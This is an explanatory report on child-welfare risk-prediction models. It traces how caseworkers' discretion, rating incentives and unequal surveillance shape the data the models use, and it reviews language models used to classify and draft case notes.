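# Frontline discretion and structural bias in child-welfare risk prediction

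## Child protection, frontline discretion and risk scores

Child protective services are the public agencies that receive reports of suspected child abuse and neglect and decide how to respond. In the United States, states and counties run them. Each report is called a referral. Staff either screen a referral in, which sends it to an investigation or a lighter assessment, or screen it out, which closes it. Over the past decade, some agencies have begun giving these staff a risk score, a number, often from 1 to 20, that a statistical model computes from public records about the family. This predictive risk model estimates how likely a recorded event is, commonly the child's removal from home into foster care within two years.

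Supporters expect the scores to make decisions more accurate and more consistent between workers. Critics answer that the records contain the same agencies' past judgments, and that public bodies already watched some families more closely than others, so a model can carry old bias into new decisions. Both sides are arguing about discretion, a worker's freedom to choose among the decisions the rules allow. A single case helps show how much discretion workers have and how they use it.

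### One referral, from the hotline to the court

Suppose a teacher in a large county in the western United States calls the child abuse hotline about a seven-year-old who keeps arriving at school hungry and unwashed. The teacher is a mandated reporter, someone the law requires to report suspected maltreatment. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied such a county, where mandated reporters made 74 percent of the reports. Haim and Vaithianathan note that some of these reporters may report every hint of trouble because they fear liability for staying silent.

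A hotline worker takes the call, asks for details and opens a referral in the case management system. The information is limited. Staff record a child's race, for instance, from what the caller tells them, and it is missing for 44 percent of the children in the county's data. A supervisor then sorts the referrals. A report of an infant locked in a car goes immediately to a caseworker on duty or to the police, and a call that alleges no maltreatment goes to another office.

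Most of the rest go to a screening team because they meet at least one of several conditions in state law. A case qualifies if the child is under six or has a disability. The seven-year-old would not qualify by age, but would if the family had two or more screened-out referrals in the previous twelve months. Earlier reports therefore affect how a case is handled before any model is used, even when the agency thought those reports not worth pursuing. Roughly a quarter of hotline calls meet none of the conditions, and supervisors decide those themselves after talking to a colleague.

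The screening team consists of a facilitator, who is a supervisor or administrator, and up to three caseworkers. They screen referrals several times a month as a side duty, in changing combinations. They have one hour for up to four referrals, and if time runs out, the lead supervisor decides the rest alone. The team reads the hotline worker's narrative, the family's earlier referrals and their outcomes, criminal history and other court involvement. Without having visited the child, it must judge whether the child is in imminent risk of serious abuse or neglect, and then screen the referral out, send it to an informal "family assessment", or open a formal "high risk assessment". State rules require the formal assessment for some allegations, such as sexual abuse. The team also decides whether a caseworker must see the child within three days or five.

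An intake caseworker then takes over and has up to 60 days to meet the child and the family, collect information and decide on a response. The caseworker has far more time and far better information than the screening team had. On the formal track, the caseworker must also make a finding on whether the maltreatment occurred. If the caseworker finds that it did, the allegation is substantiated and the adult's name usually goes on a state registry, which can bar that person from certain jobs. The informal track ends without a finding.

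An agency usually has to go to court to remove a child. It asks a judge to place the child temporarily with relatives or in foster care, and in extreme cases to end the parents' rights. Removal is rare, at about 2 percent of children within two years among the screening-team referrals that Haim and Vaithianathan followed.

The national figures, from the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment* series, also shrink at each stage. The series' 2024 edition appeared in January 2026. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a critical commentary on that edition, relays an estimate of 4.365 million referrals in the 2024 fiscal year, of which agencies screened in 47.1 percent. Investigators found 532,228 children to be victims, or 7.2 per thousand. Professionals made over 70 percent of the screened-in referrals in 2023, according to Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies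 for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*, and more than half of those professional referrals came from police and school staff. Most findings concern neglect. *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America, reports 65.4 percent for neglect and 15.7 percent for physical abuse. This matters for discretion because neglect is the category in which workers most often have to tell maltreatment from poverty.

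The number of cases that pass each stage of the child-welfare process depends heavily on local rules. Maine finds 15.4 victims per thousand children and New Jersey 1.2, but Child Welfare Monitor considers it unlikely that children in Maine suffer more than ten times as much maltreatment. New York has raised the standard of proof for a finding from "some credible evidence" to "a fair preponderance of the evidence", and Texas has narrowed its definition of neglect. Nationally, the share of referrals that agencies screened in fell from 57.6 percent in 2017 to 47.1 percent in 2024. Child Welfare Monitor regards much of this as a retreat from protecting children, while others would welcome it as restraint. Either way, changes in policy and practice change the counts, whether or not maltreatment itself has changed.

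### How routines become policy

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account of work like the screening team's in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He defines street-level bureaucrats as public workers, such as police officers, teachers and social workers, who deal with people directly and have substantial discretion over benefits or sanctions. He argues that their decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope with uncertainty and pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A legislature may define neglect, but the team working that day decides how the definition applies to a particular family.

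Lipsky attributes this to working conditions rather than bad character. Workers chronically lack the resources the job demands, especially time. He cites an observer of one criminal court who saw 72 percent of cases handled in a minute or less. Goals are vague or in conflict, often because legislators could not settle a dispute and passed it down to the agency. Success is hard to measure. Most clients did not choose to be clients, so the agency has little to lose by displeasing them.

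Under these conditions workers cannot give each person the individual attention their training calls for, so they sort people into types and process them by type. Lipsky writes that this mass processing is benign and tolerably fair at best, and at worst becomes favoritism and stereotyping.

Child protection fits the description closely. Its main conflict is between keeping families together and keeping children safe. An agency faces headlines and political pressure if a child dies after it screens out a referral, whereas a needless investigation burdens and stigmatizes a family mostly out of public view. Haim and Vaithianathan therefore expect agencies to lean towards investigating too much. Agencies also get poor feedback on their decisions. If a team screens out a referral and no one calls again, the agency seldom learns whether the child was safe.

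Lipsky also doubted that more resources would solve the problem, because demand for public services grows to meet the supply. He compared this to the Long Island Expressway, where each added lane drew more drivers until congestion returned. By this reasoning, a screening tool that saves time may lead an agency to process more referrals at the same quality instead of giving each one more thought. Lipsky expected different behavior where the conditions his theory assumes are absent, as in a legal aid office whose lawyers take only four or five cases at a time.

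Discretion is still worth keeping because it lets a worker fit a general rule to circumstances that no legislator foresaw. But it also lets two workers treat the same circumstances differently for no good reason, and this inconsistency draws agencies to statistical tools. Lipsky recognised the temptation in 1980, when he wrote that society was not prepared to hand decisions about people over to "machines and programmed formats".

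### What software does to discretion

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how two Dutch services shifted decisions from frontline officials to computers. Officials who awarded student grants once had enormous leeway. They might give a young woman less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car refused him a grant. Computers were introduced in the 1960s to store data and print decisions. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which staff still handle individual cases but through fixed templates and programmed decision steps. Next came the system-level bureaucracy, in which software handles routine cases from start to finish and a person looks at one only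 if the citizen objects. Speeding fines changed in the same way. A police officer might once have let a contrite driver off with a warning, but cameras linked to a database later replaced that judgment with a fixed penalty.

Discretion in these agencies moved to the people who design the systems, because somebody must decide what a vague legal term means before a computer can apply it. The designers of the student-grant software chose a reading of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. Such choices affect every case at once, and they are made outside the procedures, such as supervision and appeal, that developed to restrain individual officials.

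Bovens and Zouridis confined their claim to large "decision-making factories" that apply detailed law to thousands of similar cases. If-then rules translate readily into code, but law that tells an official to weigh several interests does not, and "imminent risk of serious abuse or neglect" plainly requires that kind of weighing. Their later update, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), expressly makes no claims about social work. It does add that workers who feed information into a system can keep some discretion by choosing what to enter, which also bears on child protection. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), based on two years of fieldwork in an agency, describes caseworkers in this position, who collect information about families and enter it into the tools that then inform decisions about them.

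A screening team with a risk score therefore belongs to more than one of these types. The team decides each case, as street-level bureaucrats do, but uses a dashboard that ranks the family. The people who built the model made general choices about which event to predict and which records to use, and no team can revisit those choices in its fifteen minutes.

Workers and software also differ in how they handle unfamiliar cases. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, argue that a person can notice that a situation is new, ask what the rule is for, and refine it before deciding. An algorithm applies the boundary it drew from earlier data. Its designers can redraw that boundary only after the algorithm has made a decision and feedback has arrived, often because the decision was wrong. In their example, Facebook began allowing photographs of breastfeeding after mothers protested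 against its ban on nudity, and its moderators had to work out whether the exception covered a baby who was not feeding, or an older child. They debated each case and adjusted the rule as they went. An image classifier would have sorted the same photographs according to its training, possibly with great confidence.

In child protection, the delay can be long. If a model predicts removal within two years, its developers must wait two years to see how a new kind of case turns out. The western county's model has a further limitation because its designers chose not to use the current referral. What the teacher said about the seven-year-old does not affect the score, however unusual or alarming it was, so only the team can take it into account.

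The contrast makes the worker look somewhat better than is warranted. Alkhatib and Bernstein describe what a person can do, though they also acknowledge that street-level bureaucrats can be the source of prejudice. Lipsky describes what people under pressure tend to do, which is to fit the new case into an old category. The theory therefore supports keeping a person in a position to depart from the score, but it gives no assurance that the person will do so at the right moments.

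### Three aids to judgment

Agencies tried to make screening and investigation more systematic long before machine learning, moving from unaided judgment to team discussion and then to written instruments. Three kinds of aid are now in use. People call all of them "risk assessment", so it is easy to credit one with the evidence for another.

| Aid | What goes in | Where the weights come from | What comes out |
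|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus checklist | The worker's answers about factors that experts agree are important | The worker's own judgment | A structured opinion |
| Actuarial point scale | The worker's answers to standard items | Points fixed in advance, from research on past cases | A total and a risk level |
| Predictive risk model | Records already in government databases | A statistical fit to past cases | A score, often from 1 to 20 |

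Structured Decision Making (SDM) is the most common actuarial system in American child protection. Workers complete its forms at several points in a case, from the first response to the return of a child from foster care, and the scale adds or deducts points for each attribute. Haim and Vaithianathan observe that agencies typically use the same weights across many states and counties without checking them against local cases. A predictive risk model replaces the form by drawing the family's history automatically from the case management system, so a call screener needs to enter only basic intake data.

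Haim and Vaithianathan count this as an advantage because the model is less exposed to a worker's subjective assertions on the day. Vaithianathan has led the development of such models. They are right that a worker cannot nudge the score up or down by how she fills in a form, but the stored history consists largely of what earlier workers wrote and decided, so the score still depends on those workers' judgments.

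The western county uses a logistic regression, which starts from a baseline number, adds or subtracts a weight for each fact in the family's record, and converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). In an invented example, the baseline is −4, each earlier referral adds 0.5, and an earlier removal of a sibling adds 1.2. A family with none of these has a probability of about 2 percent. A family with two earlier referrals and a sibling's removal has z = −4 + 1.0 + 1.2 = −1.8, which gives a probability of about 14 percent. To turn probabilities into scores, the developers rank the probabilities for a large set of past children and divide them into twenty equal groups. If 14 percent falls in the second-highest group, the child's score is 19.

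A score of 19 is therefore a rank. The child's estimated probability of removal is higher than that of most children in the comparison set, but in this example it is about one in seven.

The county's developers derived the model's weights from 221,519 records of past cases from 2010 to 2014, each pairing one child with one referral, and 460 facts about each. They used a method called LASSO, which penalizes large weights and drops weak predictors by setting their weights to zero. They left out direct indicators of race and disability. Most of the model's predictive power came from the household's earlier involvement with child welfare. Screening teams began to see the scores in December 2021, at least seven years after the referrals used to fit the model. The county told facilitators to treat the score as one more piece of information and otherwise to deliberate as before.

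### How widely agencies use the models

The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which oversees national child welfare policy, published a brief in favor of predictive risk models, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, on March 5, 2026. According to the brief, most American agencies still depend on manual tools, which it describes as slow to complete, prone to human error and minimally accurate. ACF presents predictive models as more accurate and more consistent, and says they take much less staff time. It also says randomized trials and other studies show that the models have the potential to improve safety and reduce disparities.

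The brief is an advocacy document. Its list of what the uses "include or could include" runs from hotline screening to matching children with foster carers, so a listed use may not be in operation anywhere. The brief is also more critical of manual tools than Haim and Vaithianathan, who cite earlier research in which actuarial scales outperformed workers' unaided judgment. Both could be right if point scales outperform unaided judgment and fitted models outperform point scales. In that case, an agency considering a model should compare it with the tool it already uses, not only with unaided workers.

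*Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a 2021 survey for the American Civil Liberties Union by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, found predictive tools in use in at least 11 states. Agencies in at least 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered such tools, while 34 states and the District used SDM. A state counted toward the 11 if even one county used a tool. Pennsylvania was included because of Allegheny County, whose hotline tool dates from 2016 and has become the most closely studied of all. The survey also covered tools for different purposes, such as reviewing open cases or mapping risky neighborhoods.

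Agencies have also abandoned models. Illinois dropped one for open cases in 2017, and an official said "it didn't seem to be predicting much". Alaska, Louisiana, Ohio and Oklahoma dropped the same product. Saxena and Guha report that Oregon ended its program in June 2022.

### The order of an examination

It is better to examine how one of these tools' data were produced before considering its accuracy, the figure a developer usually offers. Caseworkers wrote the records, so the first task is to learn how their judgments became database entries. The next is to ask whose families are in the database, and whether some are there because of over-surveillance, meaning closer observation and reporting than their children's actual risk would explain. An examiner can then consider the predicted event, which is removal. Removal is a proxy outcome for maltreatment, which nobody can observe fully, and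 it happens only when an agency and usually a court decide on it.

Knowing which event the model predicts makes it easier to understand its inputs, the way it combines the members of a household, the cut-off above which it recommends action, and its errors. A false positive, for example, is a child whom the tool flags as high risk but for whom the predicted event never occurs, so what the error means depends on the event. A low error rate in predicting removals is little reassurance if the removals were themselves unjustified.

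The remaining work takes place in the agency. An examiner has to observe how workers use the score and when they override it by deciding against its recommendation, because an accurate score changes nothing if everyone ignores it. The examiner can then estimate what the tool changed for children and families, compared with what would have happened without it, and ask whether families can find out about their scores and challenge them. The agency needs all of these answers, as well as the accuracy figure, to decide whether to build, alter or stop the tool.

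## Tracing how caseworkers' judgments become data

To learn what a model's input means, an examiner can start with the developer's list of inputs, find the form or screen where the data for one of them is entered, and talk to the people who fill it in. Those people can explain who chooses the code, how long after the event it is chosen, what that person gains or loses by the choice, and what the code leaves out.

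### One rating, from the home visit to the model

Suppose the seven-year-old's referral reaches an investigator whose agency uses the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM). Workers use this form to rate a family's risk factors and overall risk from 0 (none) to 5 (high). According to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022), over 30 states have adopted it. The boy's mother works evenings and has missed an appointment. She refuses a psychological evaluation for him because she expects it to lead to medication, and she threatens to complain to a supervisor. Back at the office, the investigator rates "cooperation with agency" a 4.

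The investigator chose that number alone, with no input from the parent. The date the form was completed matters too, because a worker who fills it in weeks after the visit relies on memory. In Washington, an overall rating of 0 to 2 led to a "low standard" investigation, which needed only a check of past involvement and some calls to people who knew the family. A rating of 3 to 5 required face-to-face interviews with the child and the caregiver. A low rating therefore saved the worker work, while a high one presumably protected the worker if something later went wrong.

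The rating of 4 leaves out the evening shifts, the mother's reason for refusing, and how the investigator spoke to her. It measures her response to the agency, but nobody rated whether the agency had offered her anything useful.

The cooperation rating can affect a model's scores in two ways. Some models take the answers on such forms directly as inputs. Others, like the western county's, use the family's history with the agency, which the rating can influence. A worker who finds a mother uncooperative may be more likely to substantiate the allegation or open a case, either of which would count in the family's next score. The rating can therefore affect a score even if "cooperation" is not among the model's inputs.

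The WARM researchers also estimated how much such a rating affects a family's overall risk classification by fitting a logistic regression to records of Washington cases. Each extra point for cooperation with the agency multiplied the odds of a high-risk classification by 1.52, the highest odds ratio of any item. Raising the mother's rating from 1 to 4 would multiply the odds by about 3.5 if every other answer stayed the same. The other answers would probably change too, because cooperation correlated at 0.5 or more with several other impressions of the quality of care. One bad meeting can therefore affect the classification through several items.

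The same workers who rated parents' cooperation also rated overall risk. The regression therefore shows that workers who find a parent uncooperative tend to judge the whole family risky, but not that the children of such parents later come to more harm. They might, since a parent who refuses all visitors also misses out on help, but *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* describes the link between predictors of this kind and repeated abuse as still unknown.

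### Two accounts by the same worker

The Washington ratings can also be checked against the narrative notes that workers wrote about the same families. An earlier, federally funded project had coded the risks described in the notes for 2,000 cases, and the WARM researchers compared those codes with the ratings on the form. They counted a mismatch if the notes described a definite risk and the worker had entered "No Risk", or if the notes described no risk and the worker had entered a moderate or higher risk. Each percentage below is a share of the cases whose notes described the risk, for the first kind of mismatch, or did not, for the second.

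| Risk factor | Risk in the notes, none on the form | No risk in the notes, moderate or higher on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home environment | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic stress or hardship | 27.2% | not reported |
| Medical evidence of sexual abuse | 25.0% | not reported |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's difficult behavior | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Medical evidence of physical injury | 9.5% | not reported |
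| Medical evidence of medical neglect | 3.7% | not reported |
| Child unable to protect itself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

Nobody established which account was right, so these are not error rates. Some mismatches are reasonable. A worker may record on the form that sexual abuse occurred, and write in the notes that the child is now safe because the mother has acted to protect her. But three of the four largest omissions from the form concern the family's material conditions. The input to a model given only the form would often omit hardship that the worker had seen and described in the notes, which is a serious gap when most findings are for neglect.

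### Ratings that decide payments

The mismatches in Washington may have been accidental, but Saxena and Guha found workers changing ratings on purpose. They studied a private, non-profit agency in Wisconsin that serves families after the state has substantiated maltreatment. Saxena observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff members, most of them experienced. Staff supplied data to four tools. One tracked federal benchmarks such as the stability of placements, and another flagged foster children at risk of sex trafficking. Saxena and Guha closely examined the other two, CANS and 7ei.

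The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment has 104 items in eight domains, and its designers meant it as a shared language for the people around a child. The state turned it into a formula with three outputs: the mental health services a child should receive, the level of foster home from 1 to 5, and the rate the state pays the foster parents. A caseworker completes CANS within 30 days of a child's arrival or move, and every six months after that, using what the foster parents report. The foster parents therefore earn more if the child appears worse, and the caseworker who enters their information needs them to keep the child.

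Staff said they raised ratings because good foster homes were scarce, the basic rate was low, and another move would have hurt the child. Some foster parents also pressed for money. One supervisor described parents who had received 1,500 dollars for one child and demanded the same "standard rate" for the next, whatever the new child needed. Inexperienced workers learned from colleagues how to raise ratings without attracting attention. Staff also had clinical motives. CANS covers only the last 30 days of behavior, but one child had a severe crisis every holiday season, and a foster parent then had to stop working to provide full-time care. A consultant edited the ratings in advance so that help would be available.

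Saxena and Guha call this repair work, the extra labor of making an ill-fitting tool work for a family. A program director objected to the idea that staff were gaming the tool. She regarded CANS as one more policy, an attitude consistent with Lipsky's account of frontline work, and said that staff "bend it however necessary to make it work for the people".

The repairs made other decisions less consistent. When CANS recommended a residential center that had no opening, staff altered the ratings to fit whichever group home or foster home had a bed. Two children with the same needs could get different ratings because of that week's vacancies. Inflated ratings also sent some children to therapy they did not need. Foster parents whose care helped a child improve lost income at the next assessment, and one supervisor said devoted parents received half the rate of others who made no effort. The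 state had expected better care to lower needs and costs over time, but the agency's data specialists knew of cases in which payments kept rising.

Interviews and meetings can establish that workers reshape ratings, and why, but not how many forms they changed. The evidence on foster parents' motives comes only from staff. The agency could hardly measure the problem itself, because its contract required it to enter all case data in the state's central system, and it could not download the data for analysis. CANS does not predict maltreatment, but a model that took "high mental health need" from these records as an input would partly reflect pay negotiations and empty beds. Incentives can also lower ratings. Saxena and Guha cite earlier research on CANS in which caseworkers, who must arrange more appointments for each need, found fewer needs than clinicians, who earn money by treating the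 needs they detect.

The agency built the other tool, 7ei ("seven essential ingredients"), around trauma-informed care, an approach that looks for the past harm behind a child's behavior. A team scores seven domains, including the child's relationships and the caregiver's capacity. Only the person leading the meeting needs to know the scoring rules, so the others are free to discuss the family. The tool makes no prediction. Supervisors follow the scores over time, and a decline, for example in the child's ability to cope with triggers, leads to a consultation with a clinical supervisor. The agency links case notes to the scores so that later readers can see why a score changed.

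Staff liked 7ei far better than CANS, and Saxena and Guha credit it with better outcomes for some families. They base this on staff accounts, without a comparison group. The tool also came with continuing training, specialist supervision and regular meetings, any of which might have helped without the scores. When a district attorney opposed reuniting a family because of the parents' past, 7ei made little difference.

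### A framework for the fieldwork

An examiner who interviews workers in this way soon needs more than a list of complaints to organize the material. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to sort it. The framework, ADMAPS (Algorithmic Decision-Making Adapted for the Public Sector), covers human discretion, bureaucratic processes and algorithmic decision-making, each with three dimensions. The table turns these dimensions into questions about the "cooperation" rating.

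| Element | Dimension | Question about the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human discretion | Professional expertise | How long has the rater done this work? |
| Human discretion | Value judgments | Does the rater see a refused service as a parent's right or as a warning sign? |
| Human discretion | Heuristic decision-making | Does a shortcut, such as counting missed appointments, replace a full assessment? |
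| Bureaucratic processes | Resources and constraints | Could the parent have attended at the hours on offer? |
| Bureaucratic processes | Administration and training | Does a manual define each point on the scale? |
| Bureaucratic processes | Laws and policies | What must the agency do after a high rating? |
| Algorithmic decision-making | Relevant data | Does the model use the rating, or decisions that followed from it? |
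| Algorithmic decision-making | Type of decision support | Does the tool recommend an action or only inform one? |
| Algorithmic decision-making | Degree of uncertainty | Can the user see how unsure the prediction is? |

The framework is most useful when its elements conflict. The Wisconsin trafficking tool sent many more cases to a specialist team, but the team got no additional staff, so the children who most needed the specialists got less attention. Neither testing the tool's accuracy nor reviewing the specialists' skill would have revealed this problem.

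An examiner can use ADMAPS to decide where to look, but it does not rank its nine dimensions or predict which will cause trouble. It was tested in eight months of fieldwork at an agency with about 900 families. *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (Saxena, 2023) places that agency in Milwaukee. Much of the close evidence on how workers produce these data comes from the research group behind ADMAPS and from this one local system, and other agencies may pay foster parents or train raters quite differently.

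### How far workers disagree

The mother's 4 matters more because another investigator might have entered a different number. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* cites research that found workers' impressions of risk vary widely, and that the race and gender of both worker and family influence them. In some cases, a worker's opinion accounts for most of the variation in whether children leave home, even where the agency uses a quantitative tool. Frontline workers also average less than two years in the job, so many ratings come from people who are still learning it. These findings don't give a general rate at which two workers disagree about the same family, and that rate probably differs by item and by agency.

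An agency can measure how consistently its own workers rate cases by giving several of them the same case files and comparing their ratings. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two workers agree on 80 percent of cases but would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values above 0.8 as almost perfect.

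A rating can have a high kappa without being valid. If an agency trained every worker to enter a 4 after two missed appointments, agreement would rise, but the rating might be no better at identifying children in danger.

### Case notes as data

Because forms lose so much information, developers have turned to caseworkers' notes. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, studied 12,391 notes about 462 families at a Midwestern agency. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They gave it "anchor" words to steer it towards four kinds of factors: risks in the family ("violent", "drug"), protective factors ("support", "care"), systemic factors ("rent", "job") and procedural factors ("court", "appointment"). They settled on 19 topics and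 read sample notes to name them. They then divided each family's notes into ten equal parts to follow the topics over the course of a case.

Among families with 40 or more contacts, the risk, systemic and procedural topics rose and fell together. A parent would lose a job or an apartment, the worker would help, and the subject would come up less often. Saxena and colleagues argue from this that no score taken at a single moment gives a true picture of a family. That goes a little further than their method supports, because a topic's share measures how much workers wrote about a subject, and the researchers warn that a mention of risk may only record a passing event, such as bullying at school. A score can also be useful on average even if it doesn't fully describe any one family.

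Their reading of individual notes is more informative. One mother told her worker that her landlord was slow to deal with a rodent infestation. The worker pressed the landlord, which helped, but then carried out a home safety assessment, which put the infestation on the mother's permanent record. Other parents missed supervised visits with their son because they were trying to secure housing, which they expected the judge to require. Their worker asked for documents to prove it. A database that counts missed visits would make these parents look less committed than they were.

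The researchers also explain why caseworkers' notes are poor data for prediction. Some workers described a child's mood on every car journey, while others wrote down only essentials. Inexperienced workers may omit their own mistakes or record steps they took mainly to have something to record. After a school reported that a boy was hitting people in the head, his worker told the mother to keep him away from violent videos and acknowledged the need for a psychological evaluation only much later. The study used notes from a team that works to reunite families, because investigators' notes held mostly first impressions. Investigators' notes are closer to the decisions that hotline models inform, so a developer who feeds notes into such a model may have to use these weaker notes.

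### Language models that read the notes

Large language models can now sort far more of these notes than a human team could. Agencies mostly test small models that run on their own computers, because the notes are confidential. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) used a model with 20 billion parameters to identify which substances appeared in investigation narratives from a Midwestern state. An earlier stage had selected the narratives that described a substance problem. After the model classified the narratives, a human reviewer checked 900 records.

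The model's labels agreed almost perfectly with the reviewer's for alcohol, cannabis, opioids, stimulants and sedatives, with kappas from 0.94 to 1.00. The reviewer accepted 92 to 100 percent of the model's positive labels in these categories, but only 56 percent for hallucinogens and 35 percent for inhalants. Both are rare, and the model mistakes ordinary words for references to them. It classified "acid" as LSD in a narrative about a solvent for crack cocaine. Perron and colleagues also compared two runs on about 15,000 records. The stimulant label matched in 92.1 percent of them, so about one record in thirteen received a different label for the same text. Such changes would matter a good deal to a family whose score depended on the label, but they hardly matter to an agency that follows trends across a state, which is the main use Perron and colleagues propose.

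The study measured whether the model found what the worker had written. A worker's narrative may report a positive drug test, or only "concerns expressed by the neighbor about possible drug use". Administrative databases typically reduce substance use to a yes or no, if they record it at all. Once a person or a model has entered yes, later users can't see whether it came from a drug test or a neighbor's concerns.

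Language models are less accurate when the task calls for professional judgment. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with a large Canadian agency that wanted to know why some cases stayed open so long. The researchers gave Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, 6,031 notes from 100 cases and asked whether each note described work on the goals in the family's service plan. One researcher labelled the same notes by hand and consulted two agency colleagues on doubtful ones. Agreement between the model's labels and the researcher's, measured by kappa, was 0.60 for the shortest quarter of cases, 0.40 for the second-longest quarter and 0.47 for the longest. Most of the model's errors were notes it labelled as work on the plan when the researcher had not. In the second-longest quarter, it mislabelled 47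 percent of the notes that the researcher had judged unrelated to the plan.

Some of these errors have technical causes. The researchers had removed names to protect families, so the model could not distinguish what each parent had done. It also failed to link a hospital's acronym and the term "Form 1" to mental health care. A stronger model with a glossary of local terms would probably avoid many such mistakes. Other notes divided the staff themselves, so the agency had no settled label for a model to match. One plan called for the parents to work with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them. Management might not count that as work on the plan, but the agency colleagues acknowledged that workers often step outside their duties to build trust with a family.

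*The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a study of how algorithms allocate scarce services, uses Moon and colleagues' method to turn case notes into labels of progress. If those labels contain errors like the ones described above, families with long and complicated cases will appear to have made more progress than they did.

### Language models that write them

Workers also use language models to write the record. In December 2023 the child protection department in Victoria, Australia, reported that a worker had used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges related to sexual offences, according to *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) by OVIC, the state's information commissioner. iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report* relates OVIC's finding that the report "contained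 inaccurate personal information, downplaying the risks to the child". The error did not change the outcome of the case, but OVIC ordered the department to block such tools.

In Britain, 85 local authorities use software in social care that transcribes conversations and drafts the notes, according to Ada Lovelace Institute research reported in CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute interviewed 39 social workers in 17 authorities, and many said that the tools saved them time (Local Government Lawyer, *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*). Parker (2026), who works at the institute, writes in *Scribe and prejudice* that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, provided that someone reviews the output properly. CARE also mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. According to the Probation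 Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's report says that social workers take full responsibility for the text but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are and in what they understand by human review.

Interviews with 39 people cannot show how often errors remain after review, and notes that tired workers write from memory contain errors too. A fair test would compare both kinds of note with a recording of the same visit. But an invented sentence is easy to miss in a fluent draft. Case notes can serve as evidence in court, and later workers read them before they meet the family. A model that reads the notes may turn the invented sentence into a code, so the examiner also has to ask whether any person ever made the judgment that a variable records.

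### What structure and second readers can correct

None of this makes unaided judgment preferable. Saxena, a critic of these tools, acknowledges decades of research in psychology and medicine in which statistical methods predicted outcomes better than experts did. Statistical methods can do this even with noisy data, because a model fitted to thousands of records gives less weight to a noisy item. In a linear model with one input, random error in a rating multiplies its fitted weight by V / (V + E), where V is the variance of the true quantity and E is the variance of the error. If workers' random errors vary as much as the families truly do, the weight falls by half.

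The formula assumes that the errors are random. If workers tend to rate one kind of family as less cooperative than it is, a larger dataset only lets the model learn that tendency more precisely. An examiner needs to know whether workers' ratings differ in a consistent direction, as well as by how much.

Structure seems to help most when an item refers to something others can check. In Washington, workers rarely left medical neglect off the form when their notes described medical evidence of it, but they left out an unsafe home in almost a third of cases. An agency could replace "cooperation with agency" with entries for each appointment offered, whether the parent attended, and the reason for any absence. These entries can still mislead, as with the parents who missed visits to look for housing, but a parent or a lawyer can dispute them. However, structure does not protect a form from bad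 incentives. The payments distorted CANS even though it was a structured form with 104 items.

Some evidence also supports using second readers. In the Midwestern notes, a case manager was uneasy about supervising joint visits for parents with a history of domestic violence, and an unfinished assessment became the reason for postponing the visits. The researchers learned of this only because another specialist on the case had written it down. Language models could do part of this checking. The substance classifier had to quote the passage behind each label, and 92.8 percent of its quotations matched the source word for word, so a supervisor could verify a label in seconds.

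A second worker who rates a case from the first worker's note alone will inherit that worker's framing, so agreement between their ratings shows little more than that the note was clear. In a more demanding check, the second worker would speak to the parent or listen to a recording of the visit, then enter a rating before seeing the first one. This is too expensive to do for every case, but an agency could do it for a random sample each year and see which items and which families produce the widest gaps between ratings.

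## Checking which families are watched and recorded

Even careful, consistent notes describe only families someone has brought to the agency's attention. An examiner therefore has to find out how families enter the data and whether children in the same danger are equally likely to appear there.

### How a family enters the data

Who reports a child depends a good deal on the child's age. The Munk School's *Hospitals, Schools, Police* summarizes research by Amanda Sheely, Frank Edwards and Kelley Fong, who traced this pattern in national data from 2015 to 2019. Medical staff were the main reporters of infants. Teachers' reports rose sharply at age five, when children start school, and police reports stayed high at every age. Home life seldom changes much between four and five, so most of the jump in teachers' reports must come from contact with teachers. The jump doesn't show whether teachers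 report too many five-year-olds or whether four-year-olds who need help are going unnoticed.

Income also affects what the county records about a family. Suppose the seven-year-old's mother attends a county clinic for depression and has been arrested once. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) describes a linked data warehouse in Allegheny County where screeners can look up a family's earlier child welfare involvement, adult arrests and contact with other county services. A mother with the same depression and good private insurance can see a therapist whose notes never reach the county. Her record is blank, so a model can't distinguish a family that paid for help privately from one without problems.

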